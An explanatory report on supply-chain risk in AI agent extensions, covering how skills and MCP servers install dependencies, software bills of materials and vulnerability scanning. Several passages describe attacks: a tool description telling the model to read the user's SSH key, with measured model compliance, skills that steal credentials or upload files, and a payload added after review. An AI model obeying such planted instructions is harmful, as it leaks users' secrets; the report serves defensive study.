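# Supply-chain risk in AI agent extensions: dependencies, known vulnerabilities and maintainer trust

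## What agent extensions are and how they reach a user's machine

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by reading files, running commands or calling web services, using the results to choose each next step. An agent extension is a third-party add-on that gives the agent new abilities, such as querying a company database or converting documents. The three kinds are MCP servers, skills and plugins. Almost anyone can publish an extension, and on an ordinary desktop it usually runs with the permissions of the person who installed it, so it can read their files and use their saved credentials. Many extensions also bring in software written by other people. Supply-chain risk is the risk of harm from the extension or anything it brings in.

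### MCP servers, skills and plugins

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. Each tool has a name, a list of parameters and a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to choose a tool. The host is the application in which the model uses these tools, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) distinguishes local from remote servers. A local server runs on the user's own machine, and the host starts it with a command stored in its configuration file. For a remote server, which runs on someone else's machine, the file holds only a web address. Using a remote server keeps the server's code off the user's computer,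 but the tool descriptions still reach the model, and the operator can change the code at any time.

A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, that the agent reads. The file has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by prose instructions for doing a job. The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. Writing a skill doesn't require programming. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) covers a full copy of the skill registry ClawHub from March 2026, with 48,682 skills by 17,130 authors. Of these skills, 44.3% contain executable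 code and the rest are only text.

A plugin is a bundle that the user installs as one unit. In *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These plugins can contain skills, MCP server configurations, commands that the user types, definitions of sub-agents, and hooks. Hooks are shell commands that run at fixed moments, such as after every file edit, without the model choosing to run them. Of the plugins studied, 34.4% combined more than one type of component, so someone who reads only the skill inside a plugin may miss a component that runs automatically.

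### One installation, step by step

A hypothetical skill, receipt-sorter, turns a folder of PDF receipts into an expense spreadsheet. It consists of a SKILL.md file and one Python script, extract.py. The user finds it in a registry, a public catalogue of extensions, where its entry shows a name, a description, an install count and an install command. The command has the form that Vercel's *Documentation* gives for the registry Skills.sh, which is "npx skills add" followed by the owner and name of a code repository. When the user pastes the command into a terminal, it starts a small installer that fetches the skill's folder from the repository and puts it where the agent looks for skills.

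No code from receipt-sorter has run yet, but when the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill into the model's system prompt. Some days later, the user asks for the March receipts in a spreadsheet. The model selects receipt-sorter based on its description and reads the whole of SKILL.md, which instructs it to run extract.py.

The script extracts text from PDFs using a library called pagetext (also invented), which needs another library, fontmap, to handle unusual fonts. If the script lists pagetext in its header and the agent starts it with the common Python tool uv, uv downloads both libraries at that moment from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. Li and colleagues note that the user gets no notice of this. The script then runs, and only its output goes back to the model, not its source code, so the model cannot detect that a script has also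 copied a password file.

The order differs slightly for a local MCP server. The user pastes a command into the host's configuration file, and the host runs that command whenever it starts the server. The command is often npx, which fetches packages from npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI. Li and Gao point out that if the command specifies the "latest" version, npx looks for a newer release each time it runs.

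The user approved only a receipt sorter, but the approval covers every later session and anything the skill tells the agent to do. How much access this gives the skill depends on the product. Li and colleagues observe that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) on Anthropic's hosted service but with full local privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code now offers isolation as an option.

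### The vocabulary of dependencies

The library pagetext is a dependency of receipt-sorter, meaning outside software that receipt-sorter needs to work. Other skills and outside services can be dependencies too. The library fontmap is a transitive dependency because it arrives through another dependency, so receipt-sorter's author may never have heard of it. Skills that build on other skills form the same kind of chain. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), a measurement of dependency among skills, traced such chains and found that 13.40% of skills inherit publicly reported signs of malice purely through transitive dependencies.

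A maintainer is a person or account that can change and release a piece of software. The receipt-sorter user relies on at least three maintainers, one for the skill and one for each library.

Suppose someone discovers that fontmap 2.1 can crash or, worse, run hidden commands when it reads a malformed font. Once the flaw is publicly recorded, it is a known vulnerability and usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so everyone can refer to the same flaw. An advisory database collects these records and lists which versions have the flaw and which release fixes it. A dependency scanner mainly compares the versions of an extension's dependencies with those listed in the database.

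Pinning means fixing an exact version, such as pagetext 1.4.2, or a fingerprint computed from the file's content, so that a later release does not arrive automatically. Pinning pagetext alone still allows fontmap to change. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every dependency, direct and transitive. Fixing fontmap's version by either method blocks later malicious releases, but it also blocks later repairs.

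### Registries that host files and registries that index them

ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, stores the files of the skills it lists. Each publication creates a version record that nobody can change afterwards, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. A user who reads version 1.2 on ClawHub and then installs it gets the same text.

Skills.sh, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, is a directory of public skills ranked by installs. Each entry shows the repository the skill comes from, according to Vercel's *About skills.sh*. The files stay in the author's repository, and the author can change them without changing the listing. Most MCP directories are also indexes of this kind. Li and Gao collected 52,539 servers from four of them in June and July 2025, and 99.16% of these were in public GitHub repositories.

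The Model Context Protocol project (2025) opened the official MCP Registry as a preview. According to the project's documentation, the registry is an index whose entries point to a package on npm, PyPI or Docker Hub, or to a remote server. The registry checks that the publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but leaves code scanning to others. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of all 72,606 version records in August 2026, found no tool definitions in any of them, because the registry's format has no place for them. Someone choosing a server from its registry entry therefore cannot read the tool descriptions that the model will later act on.

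These catalogues are young, and their sizes depend heavily on the date and on what one counts. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, put ClawHub at 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 on 22 June, with new listings already falling off by May. The full copy from March mentioned above held 48,682 skills, about 46% more than their figure for the same month, probably because they reconstructed the March stock from later listings and partial archives, whereas the other count took every skill in the registry's public mirror. The newest and largest numbers come from Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, a November paper. The latest figure for Skills.sh, from Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, is the number of skills audited by early 2026.

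| Registry | What it holds | Latest size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Skill and plugin files | 85,130 skills crawled | Paper of November 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| SkillsMP | Index of skill files | Over 4 million files | Paper of November 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| Skills.sh | Index of repositories | Over 60,000 skills audited | Early 2026 | Vercel |
| Official MCP Registry | Metadata only | 21,643 servers | August 2026 | *Same Name, Different Server* |
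| Four MCP directories (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP) | Index, nearly all GitHub links | 52,539 servers | June–July 2025 | Li and Gao |
| Claude Code marketplaces | Plugin catalogues in 1,926 repositories | 8,351 plugins in 2,018 marketplaces | First half of 2026 | Hereiz and colleagues |

Adding these totals could count the same extension more than once, because it may be listed in several catalogues. SkillsMP's four million is also a count of files, so it presumably counts each copy of a skill separately.

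### Three ways for harm to arrive

The most ordinary way an extension puts a user at risk is through its author's honest mistake. Suppose extract.py builds a shell command from each receipt's file name without checking the name. If a stranger sends the user a receipt whose name contains a command, that command runs when the agent processes the folder. A weakness in the author's own code is a first-party flaw, as opposed to one that comes from a dependency such as pagetext or fontmap. Li and Gao ran their own analysis tool on servers from the four MCP directories and identified 833 with exploitable flaws in their code.

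An extension can also be malicious from the day of publication. In February 2026 security researchers uncovered a campaign on ClawHub, since known as ClawHavoc, and traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Li and colleagues report that publishing required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. The skills imitated the names of popular ones and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. In July another campaign, through Skills.sh, reached more than 1.7 million installations before the platforms removed it. Yang and colleagues distinguish attacks hidden in a bundled script from those written into the skill's instructions, such as a final "validation" step that has the agent upload the user's spreadsheet to an outside address.

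Finally, an extension that was harmless when the user installed it can become harmful later. The author may turn hostile or sell the project, an attacker may take over the author's account, or someone may register an abandoned repository address that a registry still lists (repository hijacking). The extension may also stay the same while its dependency, fontmap, changes. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) ranks attackers by the access they need. Publishing a deceptive skill requires no privileges, whereas a poisoned update requires a maintainer's credentials or control of an upstream package.

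Some cases share features of the last two routes. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security got a skill accepted into a community repository after review and advertised it on Instagram. Its instructions sent agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled. They had planned from the start to put a payload on that page but added it only after the review, so it was not there for reviewers to find. Every scanner the researchers tried passed the skill, and they gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

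Published statistics often don't separate unintentional flaws from malice. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%, but its categories range from prompt injection (planted text that redirects the model) to data theft, so the figure does not show how many developers were careless and how many were hostile. Yang and colleagues manually rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had listed as malicious and could confirm intent to harm in 95. They reclassified the rest as benign, suspicious, or risky, meaning potentially harmful but with a legitimate purpose. The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to install a skill because flaws and malice require different checks. An up-to-date list of dependencies provides evidence about known flaws but almost no evidence about the developer's intentions.

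### How extensions differ from ordinary packages

npm and PyPI have also had flawed, fake and hijacked packages. One difference is that a skill's prose acts as code. Sentences in SKILL.md go to a model that is disposed to carry them out, whereas an ordinary package's manual has no effect until a person follows it. Li and colleagues compare this with databases, where programmers prevent a whole class of attacks by sending commands and data through separate channels. A skill has only one channel for both. A reviewer has to know what a skill is supposed to do to recognise a hostile instruction, but the only statement of its purpose comes from the skill's own author.

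Tool descriptions in MCP servers carry the same risk. Li and Gao built a tool that adds two numbers and used its description to instruct the model to first read the user's private SSH key (a login credential) and pass it along as a "sidenote". In attacks of this kind on the host's file-reading and similar tools, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all five runs on every host tested, and GPT-4o complied in one to four of five. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but tool descriptions can still carry instructions to the model.

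The model decides which of an extension's functions to call and with what values while it works, partly based on web pages and emails that strangers wrote. With a library, the developer makes those choices, and a flaw in a function that nobody calls may never matter. It is harder to tell whether a flaw in an extension is reachable, that is, whether input passed by the agent can get to it. A person could check each call, but *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that only 37.2% of 1,723 applications stop for approval before a tool runs.

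npm and PyPI also let people publish without a human reviewer, so the difference in review before publication is smaller than it first looks. They do, however, have scanning and package managers that record a project's dependencies. Majeed and colleagues point out that MCP has no equivalent of these package managers. Practice varies a good deal among the extension registries. SkillsMP runs no scanner, while ClawHub runs three and also has upload checks and moderators. Skills.sh removes a skill entirely only if it fails every partner's audits, though it hides skills flagged as malicious from search. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* advises users of the official registry to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Some catalogues are stricter. Anthropic, for example, requires local servers in its own directory to use reasonably current versions of all their dependencies.

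## Listing everything an extension depends on

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components, their versions and the relationships between them. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. An SBOM for the hypothetical skill receipt-sorter would list its libraries, pagetext and fontmap, so the user could look them up in an advisory database today and whenever a new flaw becomes public. Without the SBOM, the user wouldn't know that a warning about fontmap applied to receipt-sorter.

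### Why ordinary tools fail on skills

Free generators such as Syft, ScanCode and Microsoft's sbom-tool compile this list mainly from lockfiles and from files where programmers declare dependencies, such as package.json for JavaScript. A skill has no standard place for such declarations. According to *Skills Are Not Islands*, evidence of a skill's dependencies can appear in the header or prose of SKILL.md, or in a script.

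Suppose the author of receipt-sorter adds instructions to SKILL.md telling the agent to use another skill, currency-helper, for foreign receipts and to get exchange rates from an outside web service. Receipt-sorter now depends on both, but a tool that reads package files will find neither. It may also miss the pagetext library, because the author declared it in the header of a script. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), a study of how people write SKILL.md files, found passages about related skills in 8.0% of them and guidance on using MCP servers in 3.8%.

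Even skills that declare their packages often leave the versions open. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* found no lockfile in 69.6% of 4,259 npm-based skills on ClawHub, whereas over 90% of mainstream npm projects have one. Without a lockfile, an inventory may have to record a range such as "1.4 or later" instead of an exact version.

### Recovering the list from prose and scripts

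The July 2026 study *Skills Are Not Islands* describes SkillDepAnalyzer, a tool built to list everything an extension depends on. Its procedure is also a reasonable guide for doing this by hand.

The tool first reads the header of SKILL.md for the skill's name, version and any declared dependencies. It then searches the rest of the skill for installation commands, package and skill names, and signs of outside services. Many of the candidates it finds are false, because skill files are full of examples and troubleshooting tips that mention software the skill doesn't need.

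Next, the tool decides which candidates are real dependencies. It counts any package that appears in an installation command. It counts a package named in prose only if the registry has a package with exactly that name and the surrounding text implies a need for it. For another skill, the tool looks for a matching repository or file path as well as a name. It keeps candidates that fail these tests in the record as annotations, so a reviewer can still see them.

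The tool then repeats the procedure for every skill it has found and looks up the dependencies of every package. It keeps a list of the skills it has visited so that it doesn't loop forever when two skills refer to each other. It records services but doesn't trace their dependencies. The result is a single file that SBOM software can import.

To test the tool, two researchers separately marked every dependency in 500 skills. They agreed on almost all of them and settled on a list of 1,586 dependencies. The table gives each tool's F1 score on that list. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported dependencies that are real) and recall (the share of real dependencies that the tool reports). A perfect score is 1.

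| Tool | F1, all dependencies | F1, packages only |
|---|---|---|
| SkillDepAnalyzer | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro (a language model) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| ScanCode | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Microsoft sbom-tool | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Syft | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Cdxgen | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| ORT | 0.18 | 0.45 |

The scores of 0.18 to 0.25 understate how well the package-based tools find packages. These tools cannot detect skills or services, which make up 72.5% of the benchmark, so none of them could have found more than 27.5% of it. The packages-only column is the fairer comparison, and there the best tool still misses 44% of the packages. The language model's result is weak evidence about what a stronger agent could do if a user asked it for a list, because it comes from one fixed prompt to a model chosen partly for its cost.

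SkillDepAnalyzer's own score may also be somewhat too high. The same team built the tool and the benchmark, and chose the 500 skills so that all kinds of dependency would appear often. Most skills outside the benchmark have no dependencies, which gives a tool more opportunities for false alarms. The tool scored 0.95 again on another 100 skills with dependency chains three to five levels deep.

### What 1.43 million skills depend on

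The researchers then ran the tool on 1,434,046 skills from SkillsMP, which were nearly all they could download on 6 June 2026 and 87.4% of those listed. Of these, 36.60% depend on something outside themselves: 22.25% on a service, 15.48% on a package and 8.92% on another skill, with some overlap. Only 1.40% of all the skills have a header field that could declare a dependency, so at least 96% of the skills with dependencies don't declare them in the header, where a simple program could find them.

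More than 99% of skills have a header with a name and a description, but far fewer include the fields that a reviewer needs. Only 20.12% give a version, and 11.25% give a licence.

Names are a poor way to identify a skill, too. The study found that 58.73% of skills share their name with at least one other, and 99.31% of the shared names belong to skills with different content. If SKILL.md identifies a skill only by name, as in "use the currency-helper skill", a reviewer may find several candidates by different people, and the agent will use whichever one is on the machine. An inventory entry for a skill therefore needs the repository and the path within it, and preferably a fingerprint of the content. Shared names also limit the study's accuracy, because when the repository is missing, SkillDepAnalyzer has to rank the candidates by weaker evidence, including GitHub stars.

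Reuse is concentrated in a small number of skills and packages. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, from 0 when all targets are equally popular to nearly 1 when a few receive all the links. The coefficient is 0.925 for links to skills and 0.944 for links to packages, compared with 0.87 for npm, which is already known for concentration. The 20 most popular skills receive 14.12% of all links between skills. A flaw or takeover in one of them would affect many people at once, so a careful review of even one would protect many people.

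### From three skills to 1,754 packages

A skill that builds on other skills also depends on whatever they depend on. *Skills Are Not Islands* measures this with an amplification factor, the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones. The median is 0.5, so a typical skill brings in one unlisted dependency for every two listed. The factor is 23 at the 90th percentile and 130.5 at the 99th.

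A skill called windows-95-web-designer is one of the extreme cases. It declares three other skills and no packages, so someone reading its SKILL.md would list only three dependencies. But those skills depend on further skills and packages, which have dependencies of their own. After following every link, SkillDepAnalyzer found 1,938 components, of which 1,754 are packages and 184 are skills and services. Excluding the three direct dependencies leaves 1,935 indirect ones, or 645 per direct dependency, a ratio called the amplification factor. The researchers found by inspection that skills like this one act as coordinators, which name a few other skills and rely on them for the actual work.

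The figure of 1,754 packages is better read as the amount of outside software that windows-95-web-designer could call on than as the number of packages installed with it. Most are installed only if the agent later follows an instruction that needs them, and the study also counts optional dependencies. A user who asks only for simple elements, such as a button, may need very few of them.

Skills across the whole collection also inherit packages from other skills, on a smaller scale. If each pairing of a skill with a package counts as one exposure, 71.87% of npm exposures and 73.33% of PyPI exposures come through another skill. For example, 1,495 skills depend directly on the npm package rimraf, which deletes folders, and another 5,160 inherit it without naming it. Some skills also depend on each other in circles. One suite on Bitcoin custody consists of 140 skills that refer to one another,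 so reviewing or removing just one achieves little.

The study found 3,413 skills that depend on axios, a JavaScript library for web requests that attackers have compromised in the past, and 3,345 of them reach it only through other dependencies. This doesn't prove that any of them ever fetched a malicious release, but their installation instructions name no version, so they take whatever the registry serves. Only 194 skills had dependency graphs that included a skill security firms had publicly reported as malicious. Of those, 26 (13.40%) reached one only through other dependencies, so known malware reached through a chain of skills was rare in this collection.

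### Finding MCP servers and looking inside them

For MCP servers, the first difficulty is finding out which ones are in use. Majeed and colleagues examined where 1,723 open-source applications keep their list of servers. Most (85.2%) use a file, but its name varies. The most common name, mcp.json, appears in 30.7% of the repositories that use a file, and mcp_servers.json in 12.8%. Nearly a quarter of applications use a database, sometimes alongside a file, and the database may be the storage built into a web browser. In a few applications, the server's address is written in the program code or typed by the user at launch, so it does not appear in any configuration.

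A user with one agent can look up the right file in its manual, but a company that wants to know which servers its employees have connected will miss most of them if it searches for a single file name. Skills present the same problem. According to *@skills* (2026), the 75 agents that one popular installer supports keep a project's skills in 54 folder locations.

An ordinary SBOM tool works better on a local server than on a skill, because the server is usually an npm or PyPI package with declared dependencies. Remote servers often can't be inspected. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 3,007 of the 18,770 active servers in the official MCP Registry (16.0%) offer neither a package nor a source repository, so outsiders can't list their dependencies. Even when an operator publishes source code, users have to trust that the server runs that same code.

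Majeed and colleagues also note that no vulnerability database is dedicated to MCP servers, though general databases contain some entries. The GitHub Advisory Database, for example, lists flaws in mcp-remote, MCP Inspector and figma-developer-mcp. Users can look up a server that has a package name and version. A remote server may have neither, in which case users can't infer anything about its security from the absence of an advisory.

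*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) ranks the declared dependencies of 8,060 working MCP servers from six marketplaces, grouped by programming language. JavaScript accounts for 55.0% of the servers and Python for 38.3%. Many servers use the same few libraries, such as axios and requests for web traffic, and zod and pydantic for checking the format of incoming data.

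Guo and colleagues call this reliance on shared libraries a monoculture and warn that one flaw could affect many servers at once. Their main example is Spring, a Java framework that had a severe flaw in 2022 and that the great majority of Java servers depend on. But only 126 of the servers (1.6%) are in Java, so a flaw in a shared npm or PyPI library would matter far more. The study covers declared dependencies and did not check which servers run a vulnerable version. They also acknowledge that sharing has a benefit, because zod and pydantic give thousands of servers input checks that their developers might otherwise have written badly or left out.

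### What a list of packages leaves out

A complete list of packages, or software bill of materials (SBOM), still omits much of what makes an agent extension risky. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) give the example of an agent whose SBOM lists a browser library but doesn't show whether the agent can send an email without approval. They propose adding a layer to the SBOM that records what each tool may do, which credentials it can use, which actions need approval and what the system logs. In their comparison on 13 open-source agents, an SBOM-like view exposed 10.5% of the relevant risk categories and their own format exposed all of them. They defined both the categories and the format, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The low figure for SBOMs is more informative, though it also depends on their choice of categories.

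Other researchers have proposed similar records. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) includes a server's tool descriptions and parameters, and marks the parameters through which data could leave, such as a recipient's address. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) extends the CycloneDX format with each skill's declared permissions and a fingerprint of its content, so companies can load the result into vulnerability software they already own. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds its record from source code and lists which tools each agent can call.

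Most such records describe what is available. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a separate record for each run of the agent, which would distinguish the skills on the machine from those shown to the model and those it used. This would help most after an incident, when the user wants to know whether a malicious skill was ever active. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes also listing the model and its prompts, but provides only a specification, with no software to produce the record.

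These proposals overlap but don't define the same set of fields. For now, someone deciding whether to use receipt-sorter can get most of the benefit from an ordinary SBOM plus a few notes on the other skills it calls, the services it contacts, and the files and credentials it can access.

### Whether a longer list means a greater risk

The length of the list can serve as a rough measure of risk. Counting trusted parties this way goes back to *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), a study of npm. The paper defines a package's implicitly trusted packages as all those it depends on, directly or transitively, and its implicitly trusted maintainers as all the accounts that can release a new version of at least one of those packages. In data up to April 2018, installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Each of them mattered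 because a JavaScript library runs with the full privileges of the program that uses it.

The separate counts of packages and maintainer accounts relate to different attacks. A developer who splits one program into twenty packages adds twenty to the package count, but only one account that an attacker could take over. An inventory that counts only packages would make this developer look twenty times as dangerous as one who published the same program as a single package.

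The argument for counting rests on a simple calculation. Suppose each dependency has the same probability p of containing a flaw, independently of the others. The chance that a given dependency is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one flawed dependency is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1%, ten dependencies give 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, and a hundred give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63.4%. The figure is about 55% for the 79 packages of the average npm installation and practically 100% for the 1,754 packages behind windows-95-web-designer.

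The risks from real dependencies are not independent, however. Suppose one person maintains all hundred packages, and the only danger is a 1% chance that an attacker steals that person's account. The chance of a compromise is then 1% rather than 63.4%, but it would affect all hundred packages at once. Skills and MCP servers rely heavily on the same popular libraries, so shared risks are common. Ten extensions that all use axios, for example, do not add ten separate risks from axios.

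Dependencies also don't all have the same p, though an abandoned library and one with a paid security team may each add one to the count. If one package in a hundred is certain to be flawed and the other 99 are certain to be clean, the average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one flaw is 100%. The formula can therefore err in either direction. It also treats every flaw as equally important, although few are reachable.

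It is also not obvious what to count. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports a median of four dependencies per skill, while *Skills Are Not Islands* reports that most skills have none. The two papers use different samples and probably different definitions of a dependency. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026), a study of 904 repositories of construction software, counts flawed dependencies in four ways. If a project contains three versions of one library, all with the same flaw, it has one advisory, one library to fix, three vulnerable versions and possibly more than three occurrences.

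*Agent Skills in the Wild*, the source of the 26.1% vulnerability rate cited earlier, comes closest to a direct test on extensions. Its scanner flagged 47.9% of skills with five or more external dependencies and 36.8% of those with fewer (odds ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 2.10). The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the dependencies caused it. The study tested each factor separately, and its scanner also flagged skills more often if they had more than 500 lines (odds ratio 2.14) or included scripts (2.12). Long skills with several scripts tend to need more packages, so the dependency count may just reflect size.

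The result is also partly circular, because the scanner looks for dependencies without a fixed version, and a skill with eight dependencies has more chances to include one than a skill with two. Both percentages are well above the 26.1% for the full set of 31,132 skills, so the comparison seems to come from a smaller sample of 1,218, in which the researchers deliberately included more skills with scripts.

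For MCP servers, *Same Name, Different Server* adjusts for several factors at once, but the number of dependencies isn't among them. In its model, the number of files is the strongest predictor of whether a server has severe findings. The odds of such findings nearly double (odds ratio 1.94) each time the number of files grows about 2.7-fold. Isolating the effect of dependencies would require comparing servers of similar size, and no study of extensions appears to have done this yet.

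The number of dependencies is still a useful measure of how much checking an extension needs. If two extensions do the same job and one has six dependencies while the other has three hundred, the one with six is much easier to check, and fewer people could later change its code. Counting the distinct maintainer accounts as well as the packages gives a better idea of how many people could make such changes.

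## Deciding which known vulnerabilities in dependencies matter

A dependency scanner can check a complete list of packages against an advisory database in seconds. On ClawHub, such a scan reported known vulnerabilities in about half of the skills it could check. Most of these vulnerabilities were in code that the skill never runs or that an attacker cannot reach through the agent. Finding the ones that an attacker can reach takes longer than the scan.

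### How a scanner matches versions

Google runs OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), a free database that combines advisories for npm, PyPI and GitHub in one format. Its record for CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in the npm package mcp-remote, lists versions 0.0.5 through 0.1.15 as affected. GitLab's database lists the same range and gives 0.1.16 as the release with the fix.

The scanner reads a package's name and version from the lockfile, finds the records for that name and checks whether the version lies in a listed range. It compares the dot-separated numbers one at a time, so 0.1.9 comes before 0.1.15 and counts as affected.

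A scanner match shows only that the listed version has a recorded flaw. The extension may never load the package or call the faulty function, and an attacker may be unable to influence that function's input. The vulnerable version may not even be on the user's computer. If a skill lists a Python package without a version, the scanner picks one when it runs, and the computer may later download another. Pinning the extension doesn't fully solve this. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that pinned MCP servers still pulled in new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight.

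A scan that finds no vulnerabilities can still miss some, because a database contains only the flaws that someone has reported to it. In September 2026 the Laravel team fixed a flaw in Laravel MCP, a PHP package for building MCP servers, before the flaw had a CVE number. Barnes (2026) warned in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that scanners relying on CVE numbers might miss it. Researchers at Pillar Security found that the makers of OpenCode, a coding agent, had patched a critical flaw without telling anyone. Poireault (2026) notes in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that this left people on old versions unaware of the risk.

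Installing the fixed version of a dependency does not always remove the vulnerability. On 20 October 2026 the Model Context Protocol project published five advisories for its TypeScript SDK, the official library for building MCP software in that language. For three of the five, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), the update has no effect until developers also change their own code or settings. One of these three flaws can send one client's answers to another client. A scanner that compares versions would not flag a server whose developer installed the update but did not make the other changes.

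### From 3,188 scanned skills to 47 with a reachable flaw

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* is the most thorough test of how many vulnerability matches matter, covering every skill in the March 2026 copy of ClawHub. It deals with honest mistakes and assumes an attacker who cannot change the skill and can only plant instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent will process.

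The researchers ran Google's osv-scanner and then reviewed the alerts by hand at two levels. They first checked whether the skill imports the vulnerable package when it runs, which excludes packages needed only for development or testing. They then checked whether input from the agent can reach the faulty function. To do this, they recorded each advisory's faulty function, the input that triggers the flaw and any other conditions it requires, then read each skill's code against those notes. A second researcher repeated the work on 50 randomly chosen skills and agreed on 49.

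| Stage | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All skills on ClawHub | 48,682 | |
| With a Python requirements file or an npm lockfile, and so scanned | 3,188 | 6.5% of all skills |
| With versions that the scanner could resolve | 3,128 | 98.1% of those scanned |
| With at least one known vulnerability | 1,555 | 49.6% of those with resolvable versions |
| Reviewed by hand | 1,419 | 91.3% of those with a known vulnerability |
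| Importing the vulnerable package | 627 | 44.2% of those reviewed |
| Where agent input reaches the vulnerable function | 47 | 3.0% of those with a known vulnerability |

These percentages have different denominators, so they are easy to misquote. The 1,555 skills are 49.6% of those the scanner could check and 3.2% of all ClawHub skills. The 3.2% is a minimum, because most skills have no file that this scanner can read, and many of those still need outside software. The 3.0% is a share of all 1,555, so it counts the 136 skills that were not manually reviewed as unreachable. Among the 1,419 reviewed skills, the share is 3.3%. If the other 136 followed the same pattern, they would add four or five cases.

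The largest reduction in alerts comes from checking whether each skill imports the vulnerable package when it runs, which doesn't require understanding the vulnerability. The scan produced 21,012 pairings of a skill with a vulnerability. In 44% of them the skill declares the package but never imports it, in 25% only development needs the package, and in 7% the package belongs to test files. In the remaining 24%, the skill imports the package when it runs. Searching a few scripts for import lines could therefore be enough to set aside about three quarters of the alerts.

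Most of the 47 reachable cases are also fairly mild. Three advisories account for 28 of them. One, in the Python library requests, affects 15 skills and can leak passwords from the user's .netrc file, but only if the user has one. The other two are a stack overflow in the package yaml and an infinite loop in PyPDF2, a library for reading PDFs. If receipt-sorter used PyPDF2, a stranger could send a receipt that makes it hang, but couldn't use this bug to steal data.

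Only five of the 47 skills have a reachable flaw that would help someone attacking through an agent, for example by letting them run code or read files outside the permitted folder. Those five are about 0.3% of the 1,555 skills. Severity ratings alone would have narrowed the search much less, since 31% of the 1,838 advisory records are rated High or Critical.

### Old flaws in new skills

An extension is born vulnerable if its author publishes it with a dependency version that already has a publicly known flaw. This is unusual on npm, where an earlier study found that 93% of vulnerabilities entered projects before they were disclosed. But of the 1,555 vulnerable ClawHub skills, 1,217 (78.3%) were born vulnerable.

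Part of that figure depends on versions that the scanner chose. The share is 57.1% (435 of 762 skills) if we count only versions that authors pinned themselves, and this is the safer figure to quote. Neither percentage is directly comparable with the npm result, which counts vulnerabilities rather than skills. By vulnerability, the database already listed 58.5% of the skill–vulnerability pairs at publication, compared with roughly 7% on npm.

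These flaws had been public for a median of 676 days, nearly two years. Where the advisory was already out, a fixed release was also available in 98.6% of cases, so developers only had to choose a newer version.

Many skill authors probably never chose the versions they pinned. The Python command "pip freeze" prints every package on a computer with its exact version, and some authors save that output as the skill's requirements file. Such dumps, from five authors, account for 1,158 of the 1,350 vulnerable exact Python pins (85.8%). A single 127-line file that one author copied into 40 skills accounts for 1,092. Totals of vulnerable pins therefore reflect the habits of a few people. The dumps also help explain why so many flagged packages are never imported. Percentages of skills are less distorted, because those 40 skills are a small part of the 1,555.

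In npm-based skills, about 54% of vulnerable dependencies were the newest release when the author published the skill, close to the 58% for clean ones. This suggests that most of these authors were up to date and the flaws became known later. For pinned Python packages, the figures were 14.6% for vulnerable dependencies and 43.1% for clean ones, so most of the vulnerable versions were already out of date.

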